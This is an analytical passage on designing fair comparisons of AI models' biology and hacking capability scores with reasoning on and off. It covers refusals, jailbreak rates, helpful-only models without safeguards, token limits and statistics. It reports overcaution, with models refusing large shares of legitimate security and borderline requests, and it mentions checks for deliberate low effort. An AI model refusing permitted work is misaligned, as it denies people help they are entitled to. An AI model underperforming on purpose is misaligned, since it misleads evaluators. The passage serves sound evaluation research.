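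Some responses are also hard to classify. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts at one DNA design task, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. A tester who counts every refusal as zero will give the model a lower score than one who grades the answer. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter off, while its refusal figures for GPT-5.4 included the filter.

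Hacking tests have the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of those for help analysing malware.

Anthropic has published the most evidence on whether thinking changes refusals. These figures come from Anthropic's May 2025 card, with thinking off first and on second:

| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
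|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.64%, 0.26% | 0.43%, 0.03% | 0.12%, 0.02% |
| Harmful requests handled safely | 98.3%, 99.7% | 98.6%, 99.4% | 97.9%, 98.9% |
| Prompts where at least one jailbreak worked | 32.0%, 10.2% | 6.7%, 2.2% | 18.2%, 2.2% |

With thinking on, the models refused fewer harmless requests and handled slightly more harmful ones safely. Both changes were under 1.5 points, too small to explain most of the gaps in biology or hacking scores. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports even smaller differences for that model.

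The last row of the table matters more. Thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. If a tester used jailbreaks to get answers to dangerous questions, the model could refuse many more of the questions with thinking on and appear less knowledgeable.

The biology tests are more like borderline prompts than plainly harmless ones. On a set with many harmful or borderline prompts, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor when its thinking was off, and 31% fewer when it was on. The predecessor refused unnecessarily 22.8% of the time on one such set. If both reductions apply to that set, the rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about 12.5% with thinking off and 16% with it on, a difference of about 3 percentage points.

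Reasoning does not consistently raise or lower refusal rates in models from other developers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. No model's overall refusal rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. But on prompts about weapons of mass destruction, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 70% to 38% with reasoning on, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 57% to 67%. That category had only about ten prompts, so one or two different answers could account for much of these changes.

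None of these figures comes from a capability test in biology or hacking, so the difference there could be larger. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, in all four models it tested, the particular reasoning a model wrote influenced whether it refused. A model might therefore refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, which would lower its average score but barely affect its pass@k.

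Testers can avoid most refusals by using a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's biological tests when such a version was available. Safeguards can also hide a real difference in ability. Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Claude Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's hacking tests without safeguards, but the two were about equal when safeguards were on.

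A helpful-only version can have different weights from the released model, so testers need to use the same version for both thinking modes. Even then, they should check for refusals and low effort. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic used another model to check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for both problems. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists refusal rates for four models on its multiple-choice tests, so readers can judge whether refusals could have affected the results.

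### Attempts, token limits and tuning

Choosing one answer from several can widen or hide a gap, just as the number of attempts can, and the effect can be even stronger. Suppose a model answers each yes/no question correctly 60% of the time with thinking on and 45% of the time with it off. If the tester takes the majority of 33 answers, the scores become about 88% and 28%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 60. If the starting rates are 80% and 95%, both scores are close to 100% and the gap nearly disappears.

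Reporting the highest score from several model versions also inflates results. Anthropic did this internally for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it published the highest biology score across several versions in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5. If random variation gives each score a standard error of 4 points, the highest score from six equally capable versions will be about 5 points too high on average. A developer that tests more versions with thinking on than off would therefore give the thinking mode an advantage even if thinking didn't improve performance.

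A shared token limit can put the thinking mode at a disadvantage. For example, if an agent has 200,000 tokens and uses 2,000 per step with thinking off and 5,000 with it on, it can take 100 steps with thinking off but only 40 with it on. Giving the thinking mode a larger limit removes this disadvantage, but then the extra tokens could explain any gain.

The Claude Sonnet 5 card has a similar problem. On an RNA sequence design task, the model improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it reports from earlier attempts. But Anthropic also doubled the model's token limit and raised its time limit for tool use from 2 hours to 24, so any of the three changes could have caused the improvement.

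During one virology task, online databases limited how often Claude Sonnet 5 could use them, which kept it from completing three subtasks in some trials. A mode that makes more requests would reach such limits more often.

Harness tuning probably favours thinking in many developers' tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used early versions of the model to adapt its tests to extended thinking, and improved prompts by studying failures. If most of those failures came from thinking-enabled runs, the prompts would suit that mode better. A harness can also put thinking at a disadvantage when a tester reuses one built for non-reasoning models, as METR found with o1.

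Public test questions could widen or narrow the gap between the two modes. A model that has memorised a Cybench solution may be able to use it in both modes, which would narrow the gap. If it can recall the solution only after some reasoning, the gap would widen even though the model worked out nothing new. Private questions reduce this risk. Partners wrote 13 binary exploitation challenges specifically for Anthropic's tests, so running both modes on those and on Cybench would show whether thinking helps only on public material.

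### How to run a clean comparison

The two main runs should use the same weights, tools and questions. For tests with dangerous questions, both should use the same helpful-only version of the model. The tester should tune each mode separately, with equal effort, on practice questions that don't appear in the final test, and then keep the prompts fixed.

Wang and colleagues found that some reasoning remained with thinking off, so the tester should count the tokens in visible answers and notes as well as in the reasoning passage. If the harness has a "think" tool, the tester should remove it or report results with and without it.

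One token limit can't answer every question about thinking, so the comparison needs several runs. The numbers here are only examples:

| Run | Token limit | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Older non-reasoning model | 100,000 | The total gain since that model |
| New model, thinking off | 100,000 | The change in direct answers |
| New model, thinking on | 100,000, including reasoning | Whether reasoning is a good use of limited tokens |
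| New model, thinking on | 200,000, including reasoning | The benefit of reasoning with more room |
| New model, thinking off | 200,000 | The benefit of extra tokens alone |

The tester should also repeat one of these runs without changing anything. *A Calibrated Instrument* recommends this null test because any gap between two runs with the same settings must be noise. A repeat run would have helped readers interpret Gemini 3 Pro's 4.3-point drop in the capture-the-flag study by Honarvar and colleagues.

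Under Miller's assumptions, a paired test would need about 545 questions answered once, or 180 answered ten times, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gap. Two modes of one model may agree more often than the two models in his example, which would reduce the number of questions needed. Most of the biology tests have fewer than 545 questions, so collecting several answers to each question is worthwhile.

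The tester should publish a table showing the number of attempts, successes, refusals and runs that reached the token limit for each question in each mode. The table can omit the questions themselves. Other researchers could then run the paired test, calculate pass@k for any smaller number of attempts, and see whether a gain depends on a few related questions. If people grade the answers, they shouldn't know which mode produced them.

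Choosing the older model is the hardest part, because an earlier commercial model may also differ from the new one in its training data. A developer could avoid this by saving a copy of the new model just before reasoning training and giving that copy the same ordinary assistant training as the finished model. Outsiders could do this only if the developer released the saved copy's weights.
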